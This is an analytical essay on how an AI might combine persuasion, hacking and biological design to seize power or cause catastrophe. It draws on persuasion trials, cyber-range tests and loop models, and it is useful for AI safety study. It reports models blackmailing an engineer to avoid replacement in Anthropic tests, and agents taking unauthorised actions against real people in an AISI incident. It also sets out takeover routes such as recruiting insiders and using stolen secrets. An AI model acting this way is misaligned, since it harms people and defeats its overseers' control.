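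The threshold also depends on whether the attacker needs a particular target. If an AI could break into only the weakest 5 per cent of a thousand organisations, it could rob any of those fifty, but it could not get into a specific, well-protected electricity company among the other 950. Catastrophic plans often need particular targets, so an AI can do a lot of ordinary criminal damage well before its skill becomes crucial in Sotala's sense.

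### Manipulation: persuading one person

An AI that could reliably persuade people might recruit helpers, raise money, swing an election or convince its overseers to trust it. The best evidence on how persuasive current systems are comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations in which a human or an AI tried to persuade one of 6,923 participants.

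In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation (median 14 minutes), and rated the position again. Software randomly assigned them to a human persuader, an AI instructed to persuade by providing information, or a control chat with an AI about a non-political subject. Nobody told them whether their partner was human.

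The researchers gave the humans a good chance by recruiting skilled persuaders and helping them prepare. They ran a tournament with 1,154 entrants to find the most persuasive laypeople. They recruited 56 competitive debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The third experiment added canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

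| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with the control chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points on average. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on which group the human belonged to. No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

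Coaching helped the debaters little. They spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about half as many factual claims again in each conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. (The lead in the last row of the table comes from the second experiment alone. The matching figure for the same contest before coaching is 6.0.)

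Holding the AI to human length and speed did close the gap. It normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims it made in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups this number accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasive effect, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

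The AI's advantage thus seems to come from the quantity of information it provides rather than special insight into people's minds. An AI posing as a human colleague would have to write like one, and would then lose its advantage over experts. But it would still be about as persuasive as an elite debater, and copies of it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also persuade people to give money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the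 canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of about 15 pence is much more certain, with a range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

Participants could also easily give away a pound that the researchers had just handed them. Nobody in these experiments had to risk a job, break a law or keep a secret, as an AI's human accomplice might have to. All the participants had agreed to take part and were talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI may not have the same advantage over human persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. The results make it more likely that an AI could find some willing helpers among many people, but they don't measure how many would risk or sacrifice much to help.

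### Manipulation: moving a public

Persuading people in conversation is not enough to change a country's opinion if the effect fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants from their first three experiments rate the policies again, most of them about ten months after the original conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

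Reach also limits what a persuasion campaign can do. Suppose a campaign invites a million people to talk to its AI, and 2 per cent of them stay for a quarter of an hour. A 13-point shift among those 20,000 people moves the average opinion of the million by about a quarter of a point. Once the effect has decayed to 1.9 points, the average has moved by less than a twentieth of a point. The 2 per cent figure is invented, but people outside a paid survey have little reason to argue about policy with a chatbot for that long. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a message's reach tends to vary far more than its power to persuade, so reach can matter more.

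Their experiments leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. This could matter a great deal, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. A company that controls a popular chatbot has access to its users that an outside campaign lacks. An AI also needs to persuade far fewer people to recruit accomplices than to sway an electorate.

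According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, the safety report found little evidence that AI-generated content was manipulating people at scale, but noted that such content is hard to detect. The lack of evidence is therefore only mildly reassuring. The bottleneck for manipulation (the step that most limits a plan's chance of success) is access to people and their sustained attention. For recruiting accomplices, the bottleneck may instead be how much the AI has to ask of them.

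### Cyberattack: from single skills to whole networks

A successful cyberattack can give an AI information, money, computing power or control of machines, and can shut down services people depend on. Most attacks on organisations take many steps. The attacker has to get into one computer, learn how the network is laid out and move from machine to machine towards the goal. An AI could be expert at each step and still fail if it lost track of what it had done and what it needed to do next.

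The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), published in February 2026, stated that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without humans. Researchers had seen agents run irrelevant commands, lose track of what they had done and fail to recover from simple errors, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Inside Privacy reports that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using AI by then, but mainly to scale up the preparatory stages of their attacks.

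Two months later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, weakened this conclusion with *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI had built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also completed 73 per cent of AISI's separate expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

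By May, a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) had completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally able models could differ by three successes by chance. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier checkpoint had never completed it.

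Success on long attacks can rise quickly, partly because a small gain in reliability at each step can double the chance of reaching the end. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of one another, a 30 per cent chance of finishing would require a success rate of 96.3 per cent on each step, and a 60 per cent chance would require 98.4 per cent. Real steps differ in difficulty, but small gains still compound over a long sequence.

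The length of cyber task that models could complete also grew quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that it was doubling every 8 months. By February, AISI had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat that trend. AISI did not know whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump, and its longest tasks had become too easy to measure the two models well.

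The safety report's statement was therefore out of date within a few months, at least for the kind of network AISI had built. But these networks were easy targets, because AISI gave the models access at the start, left out active defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms. Without a penalty, an attacker that succeeds 30 per cent of the time can keep trying, and has an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five attempts. A watchful defender may shut the attacker out after the first failure.

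### Cyberattack: hardened targets and human defenders

AISI then built harder networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's computer security authority. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has strong security controls, and its builders did not plant a route for an attacker to find. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in every completed run, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

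The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The models formed hypotheses, tested them by experiment and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. In February's safety report, by contrast, agents could not recover from simple errors.

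The test conditions still favored the models in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI were watching for intruders. It also lacked the latest security updates, and one important protection was switched off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The simulated company was small, with no real users and none of the old, forgotten systems found on most networks, though such systems can help an attacker as well as confuse it.

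AISI, however, calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and thinks that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. But he cautions that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

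Human defenders are thus the main untested obstacle. After breaking in, an attacker may have to stay unnoticed for weeks, and defenders who discover it can disconnect machines, change passwords and restore data from backups. Even an AI that took over an entire network would gain only what the network controls. To kill ten million people, it would have to find systems whose failure could physically cause that many deaths, and keep them from being repaired. None of AISI's tests measures whether an AI could do this. The evidence suggests that AI is very capable of breaking into networks, but it is much less certain whether AI could cause a catastrophe by doing so.

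### Biological design: writing a genome

Of Sotala's three examples, biological warfare is the most direct way to cause ten million deaths, because a disease can spread from person to person without the attacker having to reach each victim. AI could contribute by designing new organisms, or by helping people do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The best evidence on each comes from a different study, and the two are easy to confuse.

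In biological design, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reported the first complete virus genomes produced by generative AI. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria. They do not infect people, which is one reason they were safe to work with, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*. The AI models had learned patterns from many natural genomes, much as a chatbot learns from text. They then generated new sequences, using a small, well-studied phage as a template.

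In laboratory tests, King and colleagues found 16 working phages, whose fitness varied widely. One used a protein from a distant evolutionary relative to package its DNA. Some could infect bacteria that had become resistant to phages, so the work may lead to new treatments for infections. It also showed that AI can write a whole working viral genome, which is harder than designing a single gene because all the parts have to function together.

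Most of the designs did not work, however. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch*, the systems biologist Jordi García Ojalvo notes that the models generated thousands of genomes and the team tested about 300. Sixteen of those worked, or roughly 5 per cent. He considers the risk lower than with ordinary chatbots, because someone has to test each genome in a laboratory, and he doubts that limited data will allow a great leap in efficiency. Víctor de Lorenzo, commenting on the same page, is more worried. He argues that extending the approach to viruses that infect human cells could lead to precisely targeted cancer treatments, but also to viruses that target certain tissues or groups of people. Both may be right, since García Ojalvo is describing the present method and de Lorenzo a possible extension of it.

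A computer model scores a sequence by its resemblance to other sequences, so a sequence can score well and still fail to produce an organism that survives. King and colleagues note that a single mutation can make even a very simple genome unworkable. *From prompts to genomes*, a paper on AI-driven sequence design, separates fluency from feasibility for this reason. A viral genome has to copy itself, fit into its shell and function inside a particular host. The further a design departs from known natural genomes, the less its resemblance to them indicates whether it will work, and the more testing it needs.

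### Biological design: making it in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. All participants could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The staff gave no instructions or help.

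Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). More of those with AI succeeded at the easiest task, 68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent. As with the 32 steps of a cyberattack, success at one stage is weak evidence of success at all of them.

AI may still have helped a little. People with access to it did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so it could have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably. They had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a one-in-three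 chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

These results contrast with the models' scores on written tests of laboratory procedures, where they already outperformed experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert who receives a wrong answer can often recognise it and ask a better question, whereas a novice may follow it. In one task, participants who used the models requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. Much laboratory skill is also tacit, learned by watching and practising rather than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In the task where the researchers could check, people who used AI more did not do better.

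The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. In other ways it understates the danger, because the models date from mid-2025, participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40 per cent of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The result is weak evidence about newer models, and weaker still about AI connected to laboratory robots, which could supply some of the manual skill that novices lack.

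Neither study shows that AI could give a novice a new biological weapon. King and colleagues were experts who could make and test what the AI designed. Hong's novices had a known sequence to work from and still mostly failed, so a better design would not have helped them. For now, AI design matters mainly to groups that already have skilled biologists and a laboratory. Practical help for novices is a separate danger, because it could increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. In both cases, the main limits are physical work and the time it takes to find out whether something works.

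### What each capability supplies and lacks

| Capability | What it can supply | Strongest evidence | Remaining bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Helpers, money, votes and the trust of overseers | AI persuaded strangers better than debaters and canvassers did, but most of the effect faded within months (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Access to people and their attention, and willingness to do something costly or illegal |
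| Cyberattack | Information, money, computing power and control of connected machines | Two models took over a hardened simulated network in every completed run (Help Net Security) | Human defenders, staying unnoticed, and turning control of a network into physical effects |
| Biological design | New designs, and advice on laboratory work | 16 working phages from about 300 tested designs (King and colleagues), but no clear gain for novices in a laboratory (Hong and colleagues) | Skilled hands, materials, a laboratory and time for testing |

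## How one capability supplies what another lacks

Each of the three crucial capabilities has a bottleneck that another might remove. Sotala gives the example of an AI that uses social manipulation to find collaborators who can act in other domains. He also points out that cyberwarfare can turn up material for blackmail and information about how people behave. A diagram in his chapter frames the crucial capabilities together, as it does the three takeoff enablers, to show that each can contribute to the rest. He does not estimate how much they contribute, which probably differs a great deal from one pair to the next.

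### Collaborators and secrets

An AI that can manipulate people can gain collaborators who may have expertise it lacks, the ability to do physical work, or permission to enter places it cannot reach. How much a collaborator helps depends on who they are. Sotala points out that one human could be enough for a catastrophe if that human were a head of state, but most recruits would provide much less, such as a key to one building.

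The clearest example is breaking into a computer network that has no connection to the internet. *The Digital Case Officer*, a 2025 report on AI and espionage from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, describes human sources as often the only way into such a network. Better hacking would be of little use there without an insider, but modest skill at recruitment might be enough to find one.

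SCSP expects AI to make recruitment easier. An AI could search large datasets for people who have the right access and some reason for discontent, then talk to hundreds of them at once. But the report is inconsistent about whether AI could win their trust. It lists building rapport and trust as something AI can do, but also claims that no algorithm can build the trust needed to make someone betray their country. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't settle this, because they didn't test whether AI can persuade people to betray anyone.

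Cyberattacks supply information and money that help recruit spies. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a RAND Corporation researcher and former CIA case officer, lists the classic motives for spying for a foreign service as money, ideology, compromise and ego. Stolen funds can pay a recruit, stolen files can provide compromising material, and private messages may reveal who is vain or disillusioned.

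The value of behavioural data is less certain. Sotala cites a study in which a computer model judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" more accurately than their friends did. But knowing someone's personality doesn't necessarily make it possible to change their mind. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's advantage seemed to come mostly from the number of claims it made, which requires no private data. Stolen data may therefore help an AI more in choosing whom to approach than in deciding what to say.

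Blackmail is also likely to produce worse helpers than persuasion does. Someone who acts under threat has reason to do as little as possible, to mislead the blackmailer, or to go to the police.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2016 edition) goes beyond Sotala's two examples. It lists six "superpowers", abilities that would matter to an AI trying to take over the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 post from the reading group on the book, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. Beating individual debaters or taking over a simulated company network falls far short of that standard.

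| Superpower | What it can supply |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | A more intelligent AI |
| Strategising | Plans for reaching distant goals against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Human helpers, release from confinement, and influence over states and organisations |
| Hacking | Computing power, money, escape from confinement, and control of infrastructure or military robots |
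| Technology research | Military force, surveillance and the means to colonise space |
| Economic productivity | Money for influence, services and hardware |

Bostrom argues that an AI could start with one or two of these superpowers and acquire the rest. An AI with the intelligence amplification superpower makes itself smarter until it has the abilities it lacked. An AI that is good at strategising but cannot improve itself might devise a plan that leads human programmers to focus on making it more intelligent. He thinks strategising and social manipulation together could also yield the full set. *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier post from the reading group, reports that he makes a similar argument about fast, collective and qualitatively superior intelligence.

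One participant in the discussion below *Superintelligence 8* suggested that an AI with superhuman social skills could get human AI researchers to help it. An AI with ordinary social skills and a lot of money might do the same, and could get the money through productive work or hacking. Skill in technology research would also bring in money if the AI had some basic ability to navigate the economy. The participant thought that human-level strategy would be enough for all of this.

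One reason to take the recruitment of AI researchers seriously is that, according to Mulligan, many potential sources in the field feel conflicted about their work, and some consider rivalry between countries trivial compared with the danger from AI itself. Such people might listen to a recruiter who promised to make AI safer, but they might also be the least willing to help if they realised that the recruiter was an AI.

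Bostrom's argument that one superpower leads to the others assumes that there are no competing agents. In that situation, an AI with some sufficient set of abilities can plan how to acquire the rest. But in a world with billions of people and perhaps other AIs, somebody may interrupt it. The argument gives reason to think that an AI could eventually acquire the missing abilities if left alone, but it does not establish how long this would take or whether the AI could do it against opposition.

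Some of these links may not exist. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that physicists are not running the world. It argues that training AI systems to be very good at valuable tasks such as coding is different from giving them the skills and drives of a powerful politician. If this is right, an AI could become an excellent researcher but remain bad at politics.

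The objection is a good reason not to assume that social skill comes automatically with scientific skill. But an AI that does research would not need social skills of its own if it could train another model to have them, even if slowly, or hire people who had them.

### Links among five capabilities

The table below applies the same reasoning to Sotala's three crucial capabilities, together with AI research and earning money. Each row lists what one capability can supply to the others. The labels "weak" and "missing" are judgements about how each link would work, not measurements.

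| From | To manipulation | To cyberattack | To biological design | To AI research | To earning money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manipulation** | – | Insiders and access | Skilled helpers and access to a laboratory | Researchers' help and overseers' trust | Customers, investors and donations |
| **Cyberattack** | Compromising secrets, and data on whom to approach | – | Weak: research data, but no practical skill | Computing power and other developers' research | Theft and extortion |
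| **Biological design** | Weak: threats, if people believe them | Missing | – | Missing | Weak: medicines, after years of trials |
| **AI research** | More persuasive models | Models better at finding software flaws | Better design models, which still need laboratory tests | – | Products to sell |
| **Earning money** | Pay for helpers, and advertising | Computing power and paid expertise | Staff, equipment and laboratory time | Chips, electricity and researchers | – |

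Skill at AI research can improve every other capability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. The benefits would still be uneven, because a better design model can't do the laboratory work that some fields also need.

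Money also helps wherever an AI lacks a capability, because it can buy what it cannot do. Sotala reports J. Storrs Hall's argument that an AI would gain more by improving what it already does best and trading for the rest than by trying to improve everything itself. Even small physical jobs may be easy to buy. Mulligan imagines a surveillance system that pays people nearby a small fee to take a photograph or inspect a piece of rubbish. Money is less useful when the law forbids a sale or when sellers check their customers, and both are more likely for the things a catastrophic plan would need.

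Manipulation and cyberattack strengthen each other. Mulligan notes that AI-generated fake audio and video already support phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password or other access. This lets the attacker bypass encryption. A successful intrusion may then yield the information needed to deceive or blackmail someone else.

Biological design, by contrast, needs people, money and better AI but supplies little that would help an attacker obtain more of them. Sotala suggests that an AI might extort resources by threatening limited damage, but a biological threat would only work if people believed it, and it would alert them to the danger. Biological design is therefore more likely to be the last capability used than one that strengthens the others.

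### Shared ability and replacement

Two capabilities can also improve together without either one improving the other. A new model may be better than its predecessor at both hacking and persuasion simply because it is better at reasoning and writing, which help with both. Schneier (2021), in *The Coming AI Hackers*, expects AI systems to find and exploit vulnerabilities in social, economic and political systems. If an AI uses much the same skill to find a loophole in a law as to find a flaw in a program, progress on one will tend to come with progress on the other.

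Bostrom considers the possibility that an AI could be superb at engineering but lack skills in other areas, particularly if one field of technology were enough to unlock many others. But such an AI might need a wide range of abilities to interpret what users want, foresee how a design will behave in practice and obtain materials, in which case engineering skill would come with other skills.

To test whether one capability helps another, researchers would have to keep the model the same and change what it receives. If an AI recruits people no better with stolen files than without them, the files are not helping, even if its hacking and recruitment scores have risen together. Whether one capability helps the other or both simply improve together also matters for defence, because better network security can deny an AI the files it would use for blackmail but cannot prevent a general improvement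 that makes it both more persuasive and better at hacking.

In other cases, one capability replaces another. Bostrom describes how an AI could act in the physical world by hacking into robots and automated laboratories, persuading people to act for it, or paying for services. Any of these might be enough, so an AI that is good at one has less need of the others. This is the opposite of a link, in which progress on one capability makes another more effective. Having several routes still helps the AI if defenders block one.

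Bostrom retells a scenario by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a superintelligence does all the design work but needs one person for a physical task. It could pay, blackmail or fool that person. Bostrom thinks recruiting them takes no more than human skill, and that one helper would probably be enough to complete the AI's secret preparations. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, since most of their novices failed even with AI advice. But a superintelligence might give much better instructions than the models of mid-2025, and might choose an easier task.

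Two capabilities can replace each other in one task and complement each other in another. If a secret is on a computer connected to the internet, either a spy or a hacker may be able to get it. If officials discuss their intentions only in person, a hacker may learn where they meet but need a human source to find out what they said. Mulligan argues that as AI makes technical collection cheaper and more widely available, human sources will become more valuable at the margin.

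### A plan with four steps

An invented example shows what happens when a plan needs several capabilities. Suppose that an AI has to earn some money, recruit an insider, take over a protected network and keep control long enough to do damage. Its chances at these steps are 0.9, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.7. They are independent, so doing better at one step doesn't change the odds at another. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is

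0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.00315, or about 0.3 per cent.

The bottlenecks are recruitment and the network. Even if the AI were certain to earn the money, the plan's chance of success would be less than 0.4 per cent. The next table shows the effect of improving the two bottlenecks.

| What improves | Chance of recruiting an insider | Chance of taking over the network | Chance of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
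| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| Recruitment | 0.8 | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Hacking | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.5% |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |

Each improvement alone adds about 2.2 percentage points, but the two together add 19.8, more than the sum of 4.4. Better recruitment alone achieves little because the plan still nearly always fails at the hacking step, and better hacking achieves little because the AI rarely finds an insider.

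In general, let the chances at two steps rise from p to p′ and from q to q′, and let c be the chance of getting through all the other steps. The joint gain then exceeds the sum of the separate gains by

c × (p′ − p) × (q′ − q).

Here that is 0.63 × 0.7 × 0.35, or 15.4 percentage points.

This surplus arises because the plan needs both capabilities, and it doesn't require any link between them. Each improvement multiplies the plan's chance of success by eight and the two together multiply it by 64, so there is no surplus in relative terms. A general improvement in the AI would have the same effect if it raised both chances.

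The defender would be worse off if manipulation and hacking were linked. Suppose the AI gets no better at hacking, but its better recruitment brings in insiders who can also help with the network, raising the chance of success there from 5 per cent to 40 per cent. An improvement in manipulation alone would then raise the whole plan's chance of success from 0.3 per cent to 20 per cent.

The surplus would disappear if some other step were impossible, because c would be zero. If the two steps were alternatives, there would be a shortfall instead. Suppose a different plan can succeed through either an insider or a remote attack, with the same starting chances of 0.1 and 0.05. The chance that at least one works is 14.5 per cent. Raising the first chance to 0.8 brings this to 81 per cent, raising the second to 0.4 brings it to 46 per cent, and raising both brings it to 88 per cent. The separate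 gains add up to 98 percentage points, but the joint gain is only 73.5, because sometimes both routes work and the AI needs only one.

One improvement can also reduce the benefit of another. If a larger recruitment drive alerted the network's owners and they strengthened its defences, the chance of success at the hacking step might drop from 0.4 back to 0.05. The four-step plan would then have a 2.5 per cent chance of success, the same as if the AI had never become better at hacking.

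### How loops multiply a gain

A gain in one capability can improve others that in turn improve the first. For example, an insider gives an AI access to a network, and secrets on that network help the AI recruit another insider. Let a be the improvement in hacking from one unit of improvement in manipulation, and b the improvement in manipulation from one unit of improvement in hacking.

Suppose that manipulation improves by one unit for some outside reason, such as a new model. Hacking then improves by a, which improves manipulation by a further ab. That gain goes round the loop again and adds (ab)², then (ab)³, and so on. If ab is between 0 and 1, the total improvement in manipulation is

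1 + ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + … = 1/(1 − ab).

If a is 0.5 and b is 0.4, ab is 0.2 and the multiplier is 1.25. The loop adds a quarter to the original gain, mostly in the first round. If ab is 0.5, the multiplier is 2, and if ab is 0.9, it is 10. When ab is 1, each round adds as much as the one before, so within the model the gain has no limit. When ab is above 1, each round adds more than the last and the formula no longer applies. The units used to measure manipulation and hacking affect a and b but not their product.

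The threshold resembles the one for AI research, where progress accelerates once the feedback is strong enough. But this model gives only the total gain, not how long it takes to arrive. In a loop with a multiplier of 10, each round might take a week if the loop runs through software, or a year if it depends on winning people's trust.

The strengths of a loop's links multiply, so a longer loop is weaker unless its links are strong. Three links of 0.5 give a product of 0.125 and a multiplier of only 1.14. If one link is missing, there is no loop, however strong the others are. Biological design is therefore unlikely to be part of a powerful loop.

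Several weak loops can add up when they pass through the same capability. Suppose that manipulation is part of three separate loops, each with a product of 0.2. One loop alone gives a multiplier of 1.25, but all three together give 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. This assumes that each loop can use the whole gain. That is often true of information, because an AI can use the same stolen file to guess a password, choose a recruit and make an investment, but it can spend money only once. If the three loops had to share a fixed sum equally, and each lost two-thirds of its strength as a result, the multiplier would fall back to 1.25.

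### What damps the loops

In practice, a and b don't stay constant. For example, the tenth insider at a company may only provide access to the same network full of secrets as the first. A loop can therefore start above the threshold and still stop. Suppose the first round returns 1.2 times the original gain, the second returns 1 times the first, the third returns 0.8 times the second, and so on until the multiplier reaches zero. The total, including the original gain, is about 5.2 times the original gain.

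Profits from trading may have a limit of this kind. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worried that an AI could gain a large share of the world's wealth through financial trading and spend it on more powerful AI. Another replied that people would shut down electronic markets before they let a single actor become so dominant. A third pointed out that a hedge fund's AI might make a few billion dollars, but would have to buy and run companies to get much further. These are informal opinions, but they identify a real difficulty, which is that a trader's profits depend on other people's willingness to keep trading with it.

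Delay can matter as much as diminishing returns. Another participant argued that an AI could not get sensitive information from companies, armed forces and governments until people trusted it, and that trial-and-error projects would take more time. A competing AI project might take off in the meantime. An AI that redesigned itself might also have to relearn its skills, which would be a reason to put off learning most of them until its design was settled.

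Mulligan expects AI to help defenders too, by making surveillance cheaper and searching recordings for suspicious patterns, so security services may identify a spy long after a meeting or delivery. But he thinks surveillance has limits. Many people drop paper cups in the street every day, and no system could easily pick out the one that contains a message. An AI could avoid some surveillance by communicating with its helpers only online, but they would still be exposed when they had to go somewhere or collect something. Each extra collaborator also gives defenders another chance to discover the plan.

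Finally, the information one capability supplies to another may be false. According to Mulligan, people who sell secrets sometimes invent them because they have lost their access, fear losing their income or want more pay. He expects AI to make false secrets easier to produce and harder to detect. An AI that recruits strangers online would face the same problem. AI may also help expose liars. Mulligan cites a system that detected them with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do less well elsewhere.

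If the AI believes a false report, it may end up worse off than if it had no information. In the model, this would make b negative. With a at 0.5 and b at −0.4, the multiplier is 0.83, so the loop takes away about a sixth of the original gain.

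## Which links have been observed in tests and incidents

Most links between capabilities still have only arguments to support them. Since 2025, however, in a few experiments and incidents, AI systems have used one capability, or tried to, when another fell short. The best documented are Anthropic's blackmail experiments, a test by AISI in which agents acted against real people, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, and an espionage campaign that people ran with Anthropic's Claude.

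These cases show which links AI systems have tried and how far they got, but none includes the controlled comparison needed to isolate a link.

### From secrets to blackmail

Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes the original blackmail scenario from the Claude 4 system card, where Anthropic described its tests of the model. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

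Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers (beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment* reprints the study's highlights). Each model worked for a fictional company, had a harmless business goal, and could read sensitive information and send emails without asking anyone. It faced either replacement by a newer version or a change in the company's direction that conflicted with its goal. Models from every developer resorted to malicious behaviour in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goal. VentureBeat reports blackmail rates of 65 to 96 per cent for the leading models when they faced both replacement and a conflict of goals.

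These rates cover only part of the link from cyberattack to manipulation. To coerce someone with a stolen secret, an AI has to obtain a damaging secret, decide to use it, and frighten the victim into giving in. The experiments measured the second step. Anthropic had put the secret in a mailbox the model was allowed to read, so no hacking was necessary, and the victim was fictional, so nobody could call the police or refuse.

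Finding secrets more often or choosing more vulnerable victims, neither of which was measured, could raise a model's success rate at blackmail much further than greater willingness to attempt it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one real mailbox in twenty contains a usable secret and one victim in four gives in. A model that always attempts blackmail when it can would succeed in 1.25 per cent of mailboxes. At the rates of attempted blackmail VentureBeat reports, it would succeed in between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent.

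The scenario was also artificial because it closed off the alternatives. An employee in a real company could usually complain, negotiate or wait, whereas these models had a single damaging fact and an imminent event to prevent. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use when it announced the results, according to the passages reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study that uses the announcement as reading material. The rates also describe models from 2025, and developers have since changed both the models and their training. The experiments are good evidence that a model may use private information to make a threat without anyone suggesting it, but they give no estimate of how often a current model would do so or how often the threat would work.

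### Fake identities for an attack on software

A year later, newer models tried to manipulate real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated networks, in which AISI ran seven models through a hacking challenge 122 times. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

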